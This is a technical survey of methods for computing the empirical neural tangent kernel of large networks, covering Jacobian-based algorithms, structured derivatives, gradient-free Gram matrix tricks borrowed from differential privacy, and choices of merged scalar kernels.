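# Computing the empirical neural tangent kernel of large networks

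## What the empirical neural tangent kernel is and why it is so large

A neural network computes its outputs from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training by gradient descent computes how the loss, a measure of error on the training data, changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. All inputs share the same parameters, so a step that corrects the output on one input also shifts the outputs on others. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is the matrix that holds the strength of this coupling for every pair of inputs. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. Two inputs are similar under the eNTK if the parameter changes that move the output on one also move the output on the other.

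*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel to prove theorems about extremely wide networks. Researchers have since used the empirical version, computed from actual networks, to choose initial weights, compare architectures and, more recently, interpret what a trained model has learned. The computation and memory it requires hinder most of these uses. For a language model small enough to run on a phone, the kernel on about a thousand inputs has roughly 72 quadrillion entries.

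### The Jacobian, the kernel and the Gram matrix

Three numbers determine all the sizes: N, the number of inputs; O, the number of outputs per input; and P, the number of trainable parameters. A classifier's outputs are logits, one raw score per class, which a final normalisation turns into probabilities. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary.

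Stack the outputs on all inputs into one vector f of length NO. The Jacobian J is the NO by P matrix of derivatives of every entry of f with respect to every parameter, and the eNTK is

K = JJᵀ.

Each entry of K is the inner product of two gradients, the gradient of some output a on input x and the gradient of some output b on input x′, each with P components. Each pair of inputs therefore contributes an O by O block, and the whole matrix is NO by NO. It is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

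A per-sample gradient is the gradient of one scalar on one input, and the Gram matrix is the N by N matrix of inner products between the per-sample gradients of N inputs. If the network has a single output, the Gram matrix of that output's gradients is the eNTK, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it this way. If the network has O outputs, one must first choose a scalar, such as a single logit, a sum of logits or the loss. The Gram matrix then reduces each O by O block of the eNTK to one number, which depends on the scalar chosen.

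The kernel is called "empirical" to distinguish it from the infinite-width kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers of a fully connected network with random initial weights become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a formula that depends only on depth, nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. If the nonlinearity is smooth enough, the kernel stays at that value throughout training. In the same limit, the entries linking different outputs vanish, so the full kernel is one N by N matrix repeated O times along the diagonal. At finite width, the kernel is random at initialisation, changes during training and has nonzero entries throughout the matrix.

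The infinite-width formula is a poor substitute for studying a particular trained model, because it does not include the model's weights. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) note in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* that many ordinary components have no closed form, including max-pooling, softmax and attention with the standard parameterisation. The formula can also take longer to evaluate. For a 20-layer convolutional network with pooling, they computed a finite-width entry at least 100 times faster than the published times for its infinite-width counterpart.

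### What one gradient step does to the outputs

Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the NO outputs. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀg, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηJᵀg. To first order, the outputs change by J times that amount:

Δf ≈ −ηJJᵀg = −ηKg.

This holds for any differentiable loss, at any point in training, as long as the step is small enough that the neglected quadratic terms don't matter. It assumes plain gradient descent on all N inputs. An optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient, as Adam does, puts a diagonal matrix between J and Jᵀ, so the kernel is somewhat different even without momentum.

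Now take the squared loss ½‖f − y‖², where y holds the targets. Then g is the error r = f − y, and if K stays fixed from step to step,

r(t+1) = (I − ηK) r(t).

An eigenmode of K is an eigenvector u together with its eigenvalue λ, so that Ku = λu. The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, which lets us split the error into separate components c = uᵀr, one for each mode. Multiplying the equation by uᵀ gives

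c(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) c(t).

Each component of the error is independently multiplied by its own constant factor at every step. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the component decays smoothly. Between 1 and 2, it changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, it grows, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. For very small steps, the decay becomes the exponential e^(−λt) that Jacot and colleagues derived.

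Error can shrink much faster along some modes than others. On 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 for a single-output network with layers 10,000 units wide. At a learning rate of 1, error along the first mode would halve in about 15 steps and error along the second in about 640. The first eigenvector was almost constant over the digits, so the fast part of learning here mostly corrects the average output. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from their starting outputs only along the second mode. The outputs of wider networks stayed closer to the straight line that the fixed-kernel theory predicts.

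### Why the leading eigenmodes are of interest

The leading eigenmodes, those with the largest eigenvalues, are the patterns over the data on which a network corrects its errors fastest. An eigenvector of an N by N kernel assigns one number to each input, so someone trying to interpret training can sort the inputs by that number and look at what the inputs with the highest values have in common. An eigenvector of the full eNTK assigns a number to each combination of input and output, so it must first be reduced to one number per input.

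Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the idea on a network with one hidden layer that had learned to add two integers a and b modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that such a network builds waves (sines and cosines) in a and b and combines them into waves in a + b. The kernel's eigenvalues, computed separately for each output class and then averaged, fell into two blocks of 56 with a sharp drop after each. The first block's eigenvectors spanned almost exactly the waves in a and in b, and the second block's spanned those in a + b and a − b. The second block's agreement with the waves in a + b scored 26.53 out of 28, compared with 1.80 for random vectors. Lin also found leading eigenvectors that track grammatical categories in a small language model. All of this evidence is correlational, as Lin says. Nobody has yet shown that intervening on such a direction changes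 what the model does.

The kernel's top eigenvectors may also correspond to shortcut features, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but aren't what the task is about. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) makes this connection by decomposing the function that a network converges to over the kernel's eigenvectors. If this holds beyond the linear networks where the analysis starts, the leading eigenmodes would be a natural place to look for shortcut features.

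A large eigenvalue does not mean that a network is learning much along that mode at the moment. For any loss, the first-order decrease in one step is

ηgᵀKg = η Σ λ(uᵀg)²,

with the sum running over all modes. A mode contributes in proportion to its eigenvalue and also to the squared amount of loss gradient still lying along it, and the fast modes use up their share early. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, measured where in the spectrum the decrease comes from while training language models of the Llama 2 type on short stories, and similar models on predicting the next pixel of an image. It moved from the dominant modes towards the tail of small eigenvalues as training went on, and it moved further in the larger models. A handful of leading modes from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) may therefore say little about what the network is picking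 up at that point, although they still describe the directions in which its outputs move most easily.

### A kernel that changes during training

The repeated factor (1 − ηλ) depends on K staying constant during training. Theorists call such training "lazy", and most networks used in practice are outside this regime. Lin emphasizes this, and describes reading features off the kernel of a realistic model as a conjecture that the theory motivates but does not prove.

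Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, directly measured how the kernel moves during training, mainly on ResNet20, a small image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They defined the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores any overall growth. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs (passes through the data), then at a slow but steady rate that never reached zero. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the usual cuts in learning rate did not cause the slowdown. To test how good the kernel was at each stage, they trained the network normally up to some epoch and then trained only its linear approximation, which holds the kernel fixed. Kernels from epoch 3 or 4 gave at most a third of the error of the initial kernel. Normal training had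 to run for 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs before the fixed kernel did as well as full training.

The eigenvectors also change during training. In Lin's addition network, the first block of eigenvectors already matched the waves in a and b at initialisation, but the second block matched the waves in a + b only after training. That match improved fastest around the time accuracy on unseen sums began to climb. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes a related experiment on addition modulo 97, with the kernel averaged by correct answer and rescaled to remove changes in overall size. Wave-like structure in its leading eigenvectors kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000. Accuracy on the training data had already levelled off for much of that time, so a training curve would not reveal the change.

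In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), however, the kernel of a vision transformer appeared to settle during training. The paper tracked the kernel on 10 fixed images over 800 epochs. Its distance from a reference kernel dropped sharply in the first 50 epochs, and plots of the matrix looked the same from epoch 219 to the end. But ten images give a matrix of only 100 entries, and two kernels that look alike in a plot can still differ in their smaller eigenmodes. The result makes it plausible that some networks need few recomputations late in training, but the only way to find out which ones is to recompute the kernel. In practice, anyone who wants to follow the eigenmodes through training has to do this at every checkpoint.

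### Working with J without storing it

Software for training networks can multiply by J or Jᵀ without constructing either matrix. A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) takes a vector v with one number per output and returns Jᵀv, which has one number per parameter. Jᵀv is the gradient of the weighted sum vᵀf, so backpropagation (reverse-mode automatic differentiation) computes it in a single backward pass. A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) takes a direction p in parameter space and returns Jp, the rate at which each output changes as the parameters move along p. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes Jp in one forward pass by carrying derivatives along with the values. Novak and colleagues estimate that, in practice, a JVP takes about three times the time and twice the memory of a plain forward pass. A VJP takes comparable time but more memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate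 results of the forward pass.

Chaining the two gives the kernel-vector product

Kv = J(Jᵀv),

a VJP followed by a JVP. Such products are feasible on real language models. In *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026), a check on pretrained Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters uses them to apply a kernel of the same kind, built from the models' internal states instead of their logits. What they do not provide is the matrix itself: each one gives the action of K on a single vector, and recovering all the entries that way would take NO of them.

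Reversing the order of the factors gives JᵀJ, a P by P matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JJᵀu = λu with λ above zero, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu), so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ. The same argument works in reverse. Each pattern over the data therefore has a corresponding direction in parameter space. If both have length 1, a small step of length ε along that direction changes the outputs by about ε√λ times the pattern. One can work with whichever matrix is smaller. JᵀJ is also part of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Novak and colleagues note that, for the squared loss, the two matrices are equal once the error reaches zero.

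### The sizes for a small language model

Lin's language-model experiment is an example with realistic proportions. It uses Gemma-3-270M, which Google released in August 2025. The model has 270 million parameters, with 170 million in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and 100 million in the transformer blocks that process those vectors (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*). Its vocabulary has 262,144 tokens. Its residual width is 640, which is the number of components in the vector that passes from block to block and from which the last layer computes the logits. The inputs are 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories, and only the prediction of the next token counts for each passage.

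So N is 1,024, O is 262,144 and P is about 270 million. The product NO is 268,435,456, almost the same as P. The Jacobian is therefore nearly square, and switching from JJᵀ to JᵀJ saves nothing. At four bytes per number, the sizes are as follows.

| Object | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian J | 268 million × 270 million | about 290 petabytes |
| Full eNTK | 268 million × 268 million | about 290 petabytes |
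| One scalar gradient for every input | 1,024 × 270 million | about 1.1 terabytes |
| Kernel over the 640 residual components | 655,360 × 655,360 | about 1.7 terabytes |
| One vector v over all outputs | 268 million | about 1.1 gigabytes |
| N by N kernel | 1,024 × 1,024 | about 4 megabytes |

The full eNTK is so large mainly because of the vocabulary size. It is O² times larger than the matrix in the table's last row, a factor of roughly 69 billion. Image classifiers have far fewer outputs but usually more inputs, and they run into the same problem a little later. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023) puts the full kernel for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, at over 1.8 terabytes in double precision. The table also shows that a small kernel can require a large computation. The 4-megabyte matrix comes from 1.1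 terabytes of gradients, which a program has to produce and multiply together even if it never holds them all in memory at once.

Better algorithms can exploit the structure of the network without losing anything, but the full result still takes up 290 petabytes. Any further reduction means giving something up. Keeping a single scalar per input instead of the separate outputs reduces the kernel to N by N. A random projection can shorten each gradient from P numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the inner products. Using fewer data points shrinks both the Jacobian and the kernel, but one must then infer the patterns on the inputs left out. Restricting the derivatives to one layer or one weight matrix gives only the part of the kernel that those parameters contribute. Researchers who don't need the modes themselves can measure summaries of the spectrum, such as the sum of the eigenvalues,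 without computing any eigenvectors.

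## Computing the exact kernel by using the network's structure

Novak and colleagues argue that a program can compute the full eNTK exactly if it takes advantage of how network layers are built, and they demonstrate this at length. Before their paper, several groups had used the eNTK to predict how easily a network would train, including classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The full kernel took too much computation, so these groups used the kernel of a single scalar, either one logit or the sum of all 1,000. Novak and colleagues claim that this substitution makes the predictions worse, but they never test the claim by making the same prediction from both kernels and comparing the results. In an appendix, they also accept that the scalar version can be justified for wide enough networks, where the entries linking different outputs often shrink towards zero.

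### Three algorithms for the same matrix

Novak and colleagues compare three algorithms that return the same matrix, up to rounding, and differ only in the order of the multiplications. Let F be the time one forward pass takes on one input.

Jacobian contraction is the baseline, and Novak and colleagues think most earlier work, probably all of it, used this method. For each input, the program computes O gradients with O vector-Jacobian products, one per output. It then takes the inner product of every pair of gradients across all inputs. The first step takes time NOF. The second nearly always takes longer, N²O²P, because there are N²O² entries and each needs P multiplications. Since the inner product of two gradients is a sum over layers, the program can process one layer at a time and add each result to a running total. It then has to hold only that layer's gradients in memory, for every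 input and output, instead of the whole Jacobian.

The second algorithm, NTK-vector products, avoids the pairwise inner products by using the kernel-vector product J(Jᵀv). For two inputs x and x′, and a vector v with a 1 for one output and 0 for the others, a VJP at x′ followed by a JVP at x gives one column of the O by O block for that pair. Doing this for all O outputs and all N² pairs takes time N²OF, which is an improvement when F is smaller than OP. In a fully connected network, a forward pass uses each weight once, so F is about the same as P and the saving is a factor of O. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, which makes F much larger than P, and the advantage can disappear. There is also no saving when the network has only one output.

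The third algorithm, structured derivatives, starts from the chain rule. A weight matrix W can only affect the network's outputs through the output z of its own layer. The contribution of that layer to one block of the kernel is therefore a product of four matrices:

(∂f/∂z) (∂z/∂W) (∂z′/∂W)ᵀ (∂f′/∂z′)ᵀ,

where the primes mark the second input. Multiplying the first two together, then the last two, and then combining the results is Jacobian contraction. Working from one end to the other is an NTK-vector product. A third possibility is to start with the two factors in the middle, which ordinary automatic differentiation can't do because it never constructs them. These factors are very large, but in most layers they consist of a few numbers repeated in a regular pattern. Novak and colleagues' program looks up the pattern for each type of operation, computes only the part that doesn't repeat,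 and picks the cheapest order of multiplication.

### The identity for a dense layer

The pattern is simplest in a dense layer, which multiplies its input h by a weight matrix to produce z = Wh. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of one network output with respect to z. Since z_j is the sum of W_jk h_k over k, the derivative of the network output with respect to the weight W_jk is δ_j h_k. The gradient for the whole matrix is thus a multiplication table, with the entries of δ down the side and the entries of h along the top. The inner product of two such tables is

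Σ_jk (δ_j h_k)(δ′_j h′_k) = (Σ_k h_k h′_k)(Σ_j δ_j δ′_j) = (h·h′)(δ·δ′).

The double sum splits into a product of two single sums. For a layer with m inputs and q outputs, this replaces mq multiplications with about m + q. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

A network with O outputs has one vector δ for each of them. Stacking these as the rows of a matrix D, with O rows and q columns, gives the layer's contribution to the block for x and x′:

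K_layer(x, x′) = (h·h′) D D′ᵀ.

Each layer contributes the inner product of its inputs, h·h′, times the product of its output derivatives. Adding up the contributions of all layers gives the exact block. A bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the same rule covers it. In the last layer, the outputs are the logits, so the matrix of output derivatives, D, is the identity, and the contribution is h·h′ along the diagonal of the block and zero elsewhere.

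Novak and colleagues work out how much time and memory each method needs for a fully connected network with L hidden layers of width m. The memory column excludes the kernel's N²O² entries, which every method has to store.

| Algorithm | Time, any network | Time, fully connected | Extra memory, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | NOF + N²O²P | N²O²Lm² + N²O³m | NOm² + NO²m + NLm + Lm² |
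| NTK-vector products | N²OF | N²OLm² + N²O²m | NOm² + NO²m + NLm + Lm² |
| Structured derivatives | NOF + the four-matrix products | NOLm² + N²O²Lm + N²O³ | NOm + NLm + Lm² |

For a network with 10 hidden layers of width 1,000 and 100 outputs, evaluated on 100 inputs, Jacobian contraction needs about 10¹⁵ operations, NTK-vector products about 10¹³ and structured derivatives about 1.1 × 10¹², ignoring constant factors. In addition to the kernel's 100 million entries, Jacobian contraction and NTK-vector products each store about 11 billion numbers, and structured derivatives store 21 million.

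Structured derivatives lose their speed advantage when the network has more outputs (O) than its layers are wide (m). The largest term in their computing time then grows as O²m, compared with Om² for NTK-vector products. Image classifiers usually have fewer outputs than their layer width, or about as many, but language models have far more. Gemma-3-270M has over 400 times as many outputs as residual components. In a fully connected network with those proportions, NTK-vector products would be faster by at least that factor. The factor would be different for a transformer, which isn't fully connected and reuses its weights at every token.

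### Tests on a 10-layer network and on ImageNet models

Novak and colleagues first timed the algorithms on a fully connected network with 10 layers and inputs of only three numbers, varying the width and the number of outputs. The operation counts matched the formulas, but running times matched them less well because of fixed overheads and the behaviour of the compiler. Structured derivatives were consistently the fastest, often by orders of magnitude. They took less time than computing the Jacobian alone, because they never compute the gradients with respect to the weights. They also handled layers up to 8 times wider before running out of memory. Since the size of a weight matrix grows with the square of the width, those networks had up to 64 times as many parameters.

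NTK-vector products sped up the computation less reliably. On graphics processors (GPUs), they gave a solid improvement over Jacobian contraction only with the largest number of outputs tested. With 16 outputs, they were about as fast, and sometimes slower. Novak and colleagues suspect the cause is the implementation, which relies on the compiler to detect that it can reuse the same intermediate results for many pairs of inputs.

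They then tested ImageNet models: residual networks of several sizes, vision transformers, hybrids of the two, and MLP-Mixers (which replace attention with dense layers). For each pair of inputs they computed the full 1,000 by 1,000 block, which they say takes 1,000 times more compute than the scalar kernels of earlier work. Structured derivatives were often the only method that fitted in memory. NTK-vector products were generally the wrong choice for a single logit, as expected from the formulas for networks that reuse their weights, but with 1,000 logits they performed about as well as the other methods or better.

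The inputs in these tests were random arrays in the shape of a photograph. That is enough to measure speed and memory, but the resulting kernels contain no information about what the models learned from real images. The tests also did not produce a large kernel. The reported seconds per pair are the time to compute one block of a million entries, and the kernel for a dataset of 1,000 images has a million such blocks (about half that many after allowing for symmetry).

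The practical gain is clearer from published experiments. An earlier group computed the finite-width kernel of a 20-layer convolutional network with 128 channels for a two-class task. With the same type of GPU, Novak and colleagues could compute it for 2,048 channels, which means at least 256 times as many parameters.

### Software for the exact kernel

The three algorithms are part of Neural Tangents, an open-source package for JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. A single function lets the user choose one of them, or have the program count the operations for each at compile time and select the one that needs the fewest.

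Structured derivatives depend on JAX more than the other two methods do. JAX builds every computation from about 136 basic operations, and covering every pair of them would have taken more than 10,000 rules. Novak and colleagues avoided this by first replacing the network with its linear approximation in the parameters, which has the same kernel and can be built from just 56 linear operations. They then wrote one rule per operation to describe the pattern in its derivatives, and left the multiplication to a general routine. At release, they had rules for 21 operations, enough for all the speedups above. PyTorch, the more widely used library, has over 400 basic operations and no equivalent of the linearisation step. Its tutorial on neural tangent kernels covers only Jacobian contraction and NTK-vector products.

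According to the package's list of known issues, as of 2022 Novak and colleagues had not tested structured derivatives on code that uses compiled loops, gradient checkpointing (which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results) or communication between several processors. Training code for large language models commonly uses all three, so someone who wants the exact kernel of such a model may first have to rewrite its code in a simpler form.

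### The Gram matrix without any gradients

The identity for dense layers is just as useful when there is only one scalar per input. D then has a single row, so the layer contributes (h·h′)(δ·δ′) to each entry of the Gram matrix.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs receives (1, 2) on the first example and (2, 0) on the second, and the derivatives of the scalar with respect to the layer's outputs are (3, 1) and (1, −1). The inner product of the inputs is 1·2 + 2·0 = 2, and the inner product of the derivatives is 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2, so their product is 4. Forming the weight gradients gives the same result. The first gradient has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and the second has rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 6 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 4.

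For a whole batch, put the layer's inputs in the rows of a matrix H and the derivatives in the rows of a matrix Δ. The layer's contribution to the Gram matrix is

(HHᵀ) ∘ (ΔΔᵀ),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Both factors are N by N, and GPUs compute products like HHᵀ very quickly. The program adds these contributions over the layers, and at no point does it form a gradient with P components.

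Everything in the formula comes from an ordinary backward pass. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) explains why one pass is enough for the whole batch. Backpropagating the sum of all the examples' losses gives the derivative of that sum with respect to each example's layer outputs. Those outputs affect only that example's loss, so the result is the derivative of its own loss. The argument fails if a layer mixes examples, as batch normalisation does during training. Any scalar can replace the loss, and using a logit or a sum of logits gives the corresponding Gram matrix.

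### Sequences of tokens

A language model applies each weight matrix to every token of a passage. The gradient for one passage is therefore a sum of T multiplication tables, one per token. Taking the inner product of two such sums produces a term for every combination of a token t in the first passage and a token u in the second:

Σ_t Σ_u (h_t·h′_u)(δ_t·δ′_u).

Every token in one passage must be paired with every token in the other, because all tokens share the same weights. For passages of T tokens, one computes a T by T table of inner products between the layer's inputs and another between the derivatives, multiplies the two entry by entry, and adds up the result. The amount of computation grows with the square of the passage length, while the size of the gradient doesn't depend on it, so for long enough passages, forming the gradient takes less computation.

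The number of tokens, T, at which forming the gradient becomes faster than using the token tables depends on how many inner products one needs. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) counts the operations for gradient norms, which require only each gradient's inner product with itself. For a layer with m inputs and q outputs, the token tables take 2T²(m + q) operations per example, and forming the gradient takes 2Tmq. The tables are therefore faster when T is below mq/(m + q), which is 320 tokens for a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs.

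The rule for memory allows slightly longer sequences. In Wang and colleagues' version, which is for the inner product of two gradients, the tables take less memory as long as 2T² is less than mq, which is up to 452 tokens in the same layer.

The comparison is very different for a full Gram matrix, because the program can form each gradient once and reuse it in inner products with the gradients of all the other inputs. Each inner product takes only 2mq operations, whereas the token tables must be recomputed for every pair, which takes 2T²(m + q) operations. With many inputs, the tables are faster only if T² is below mq/(m + q), which for the 640 by 640 layer means passages of at most 17 tokens.

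Lin's 1,024 passages of 64 tokens are well above that limit. For one 640 by 640 layer, forming the gradients and multiplying all pairs takes about 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations, while the token tables take about 5.5 × 10¹², or 11 times as many. The gradients of that layer occupy 1.7 gigabytes, so a program that processes one layer at a time can run on an ordinary GPU without storing the 1.1 terabytes of gradients for the whole model. Avoiding gradients is therefore often slower for Gram matrices over text, even at lengths where the usual rule recommends it.

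*Dr. Post-Training* (2026), on selecting training data for language models, makes much the same point. Earlier literature dismissed forming the gradients as too computationally demanding. *Dr. Post-Training* observes that the computation for the token tables grows quadratically with the sequence length and also increases with the number of target examples, since every training example has to be compared with every target. In a Gram matrix, every input is also a target, so there are as many targets as inputs.

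The embedding is an exception. Looking up a token's vector is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a single 1 in it, so h_t·h′_u equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and only pairs of identical tokens contribute. With Gemma's vocabulary, a full gradient for the embedding has 168 million components, whereas two passages of 64 tokens have 4,096 pairs to check, most of which don't match. It therefore makes sense to choose separately for each layer whether to form the full gradient or sum over pairs of tokens. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes a method for computing gradient norms, called the mixed ghost norm, that uses the more efficient of the two techniques in each layer.

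### Shared weights

Adding up the layers' contributions is correct only if each layer has its own weights, but many language models reuse the embedding as the output layer that computes the logits. Gemma-3-270M must be one of them, since its embedding and transformer blocks account for all 270 million parameters.

If a network uses the same matrix in two places, the matrix's gradient is a sum G₁ + G₂, with one term from each place. Its inner product with another example's gradient, G₁′ + G₂′, therefore includes the cross terms G₁·G₂′ and G₂·G₁′ as well as G₁·G₁′ and G₂·G₂′. A program that treats the two places as separate layers omits the cross terms and returns a wrong Gram matrix without any warning. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that the standard method for computing gradient norms makes this assumption. *Delving into Differentially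 Private Transformer* (2024) gives an algorithm that corrects the error by computing the cross term from the layer's inputs and derivatives, again without forming the gradient. Structured derivatives already include the cross terms, because Novak and colleagues' sum runs over all pairs of places where a parameter appears.

### From gradient norms to inner products

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) used this trick before the neural tangent kernel was introduced. It computed the length of each example's gradient, which is useful for training methods that pick examples with large gradients more often. The squares of these lengths are the diagonal of the Gram matrix, the only part the paper computed. Setting h′ = h and δ′ = δ in the identity shows that the squared length of a layer's gradient is the squared length of its input times the squared length of its derivatives.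 Running backpropagation separately for every example would roughly double the number of operations, and the slowdown in practice is much larger because GPUs are efficient only on whole batches. Goodfellow's method adds work proportional to the width of the layers, while backpropagation itself takes work proportional to the square of the width.

Privacy researchers made this a standard tool. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. The usual way to achieve it is to cap the length of each example's gradient and then add random noise, which requires knowing the length of every gradient at every step. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extended Goodfellow's formula to sequences using the token tables. They called the method ghost clipping because it never forms the individual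 gradients. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the embedding gradients of just ten examples would have taken about 1.5 gigabytes.

In their tests, ghost clipping used a third of the memory of Opacus, a PyTorch package that formed the gradients explicitly. It could also train GPT-2-large on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, where Opacus could not fit even one example. It processed only about 10% more examples in the same time than an earlier method that forms gradients for one layer at a time. That earlier method is close to the layer-by-layer approach that the operation counts favour for a Gram matrix, so the small gap is encouraging. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) extended ghost clipping to convolutional layers.

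Wang and colleagues went from computing gradient lengths to computing inner products between the gradients of different examples. They wanted to know how much each training example helps or harms a model on a given validation example, which to first order is the inner product of the two gradients times the learning rate. Their "ghost dot-product" computes this inner product from the backward pass that training needs anyway. It added hardly any time to training GPT-2-small on one GPU, and was over 30 times faster than a direct implementation with per-sample gradients. These measurements used a single validation example. A Gram matrix of N inputs needs N times as many inner products, so these timings don't carry over to it.

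Wang and colleagues also note that the method doesn't extend directly to the Adam optimiser. Adam multiplies each weight's term in the identity's double sum by a scaling factor s_jk, so the sum no longer splits into two. Computing the kernel that matches Adam's updates therefore requires forming the gradients or finding another method.

More recent work uses the same trick in several forms. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) writes the norm as a single sum over products of arrays, so existing software can automatically find a good order of multiplication, much like the routine in Neural Tangents. It also notes that, at some point, forming the gradient becomes more efficient because it moves less data through memory. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) presents the ghost dot-product as a way to avoid storing P numbers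 for every example in the batch.

*Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) comes closest to computing the kernel itself. It scores how much a training step could disclose about each example. The original score requires a P by P matrix built from the gradients of the whole dataset. The paper's algorithm, BS-Ghost GNQ, restricts the calculation to the current batch of B examples and rewrites it in terms of the B by B Gram matrix of their gradients, again exchanging JᵀJ for JJᵀ. To get eigenmodes, a user could replace the loss with the scalar of interest and diagonalise the resulting Gram matrix. The batch would have to include all N inputs, or the program would also have to compute inner products between gradients from different batches, because the Gram matrices of separate batches give only the diagonal blocks of the full matrix.

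### The size of the finished matrix

Mohamadi and colleagues object to computing the full kernel because an NO by NO matrix is too large, however fast a program computes its entries. The matrix for a thousand ImageNet photographs, for example, would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Extracting its eigenmodes with a standard routine would then take time that grows with the cube of NO.

All three of Novak and colleagues' algorithms scale as N²O² in both time and memory, which they acknowledge can be too much for large datasets or many outputs. For those cases, they list alternatives such as using few inputs, as earlier studies did with batches of between 25 and 128, or multiplying the kernel by vectors without ever storing it. Each of these products takes about as long as one backward pass over the data, and some methods for finding eigenmodes need nothing else from the kernel. Novak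 and colleagues also mention the scalar kernels that they had criticised, and point out that structured derivatives make those faster too.

The exact methods are therefore practical in two situations. If NO is at most tens of thousands, the full kernel fits on one machine, and there is little reason to approximate it. For example, 1,000 images in ten classes give a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, which takes up 400 megabytes. If O is large but one scalar per input is enough, the Gram matrix for that scalar is small enough to compute exactly.

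## Merging the outputs into a sum-of-logits, trace or loss-gradient kernel

Computing a Gram matrix instead of the full eNTK requires choosing which scalar to use for each input. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a single N by N kernel can represent all the outputs, and they recommend the sum of the logits. Other groups have used a single logit, an average over all the logits, or the loss. The logit-based kernels nearly agree for wide networks with random weights, but they can differ greatly after training. There is also a specific reason to be wary of the sum with the usual classification loss.

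### One formula for the merged kernels

Let K(xᵢ, xⱼ) be the O by O block of the eNTK for the inputs xᵢ and xⱼ. To merge the outputs, choose a vector vᵢ of O weights for each input and combine the logits into the single number vᵢᵀf(xᵢ). If we hold the weights constant, the inner product of the gradients for two inputs is

vᵢᵀ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) vⱼ.

The merged kernel replaces each block with a weighted sum of its O² entries. A program can compute this sum without constructing the block, because one VJP per input gives the gradient of the merged output.

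Setting one entry of v to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the single-logit kernel. Setting every entry to 1/√O gives the sum-of-logits kernel. Setting vᵢ to the derivatives of the loss on input i with respect to that input's logits gives the Gram matrix of loss gradients.

The trace kernel needs more than one v because it sums the single-logit kernels of all O outputs. This sum uses only the diagonal entries of each O × O block. Dividing it by O gives the average over outputs.

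Suppose a network has two outputs, and the block for some pair of inputs is

[[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

The single-logit value is 2 for either output, and so is the mean of the diagonal. The sum-of-logits value is (2 − 1 − 1 + 2)/2 = 1. The two differ because the sum of logits includes the off-diagonal entries. For any number of outputs,

sum-of-logits value = mean of the diagonal + (sum of the off-diagonal entries)/O.

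A block has O diagonal entries and O(O − 1) off-diagonal ones, so small off-diagonal entries can have a large effect on their sum if most have the same sign. With 1,000 classes and equal diagonal entries, the sum-of-logits value would be zero if each off-diagonal entry were −1/999 times a diagonal entry.

If every vᵢ has length 1, the k-th largest eigenvalue of the merged kernel is at most the k-th largest eigenvalue of the eNTK, by a standard result on compressed matrices. Merging can still weaken or hide a leading mode.

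### Random weights in the last layer

The case for merging rests on the network's last layer. Suppose the earlier layers compute a vector h of n features and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row w_a for each output a. The entry of the block for outputs a and b is then

w_aᵀ M w_b, plus h·h′ if a = b,

where M is the n by n kernel of the features for the same pair of inputs. The h·h′ is the last layer's own contribution.

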